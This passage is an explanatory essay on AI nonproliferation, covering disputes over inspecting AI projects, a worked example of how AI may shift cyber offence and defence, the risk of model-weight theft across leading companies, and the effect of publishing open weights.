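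Experts disagree about whether inspectors could enforce limits on AI. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the 2025 collection, reply that military and civilian AI are often identical, so inspections would expose economic and military secrets. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military systems easier to recognise. A very large training project might be visible from its buildings and power use, but a stolen model running on ordinary computers would be hard to find under either approach.

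Defences against AI-enabled attacks may also improve more than defences against nuclear weapons have, where a single warhead that gets through can destroy a city. Suppose a computer network has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender independently find the same share of them. The attacker can use only the flaws the defender has missed. The attacker has about one usable flaw if each side finds 1 per cent, 25 if each finds half, and about one again if each finds 99 per cent. Better AI could therefore make cyberattacks more dangerous for a while and then less dangerous, provided defenders repaired the flaws they found. But Hendrycks and colleagues expect attackers to keep the advantage in bioterrorism and attacks on infrastructure.

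Private companies develop and hold most of the leading systems, which makes it difficult to count the holders. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) describes six Chinese companies copying the models of four American ones. There are 45 possible pairs among these ten companies but only one pair of governments. Because companies do not go to war, the number of states is the better guide to the risk of war, but the number of companies matters more for theft and accidents. If each of the four American developers had an independent 10 per cent chance of losing its model weights in a given year, the chance that at least one did would be 34 per cent.

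Governments guard their own nuclear weapons, but they have to persuade or compel companies to protect AI models. Gupta reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* that Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thinks the companies should face stricter requirements. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official, says the companies also need classified information about threats and other help from the government.

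Companies can also deliberately increase the number of holders by publishing a model's weights, as several Chinese developers do. Anyone with enough computing power can then run the model, and RAND points out that securing individual copies becomes pointless.
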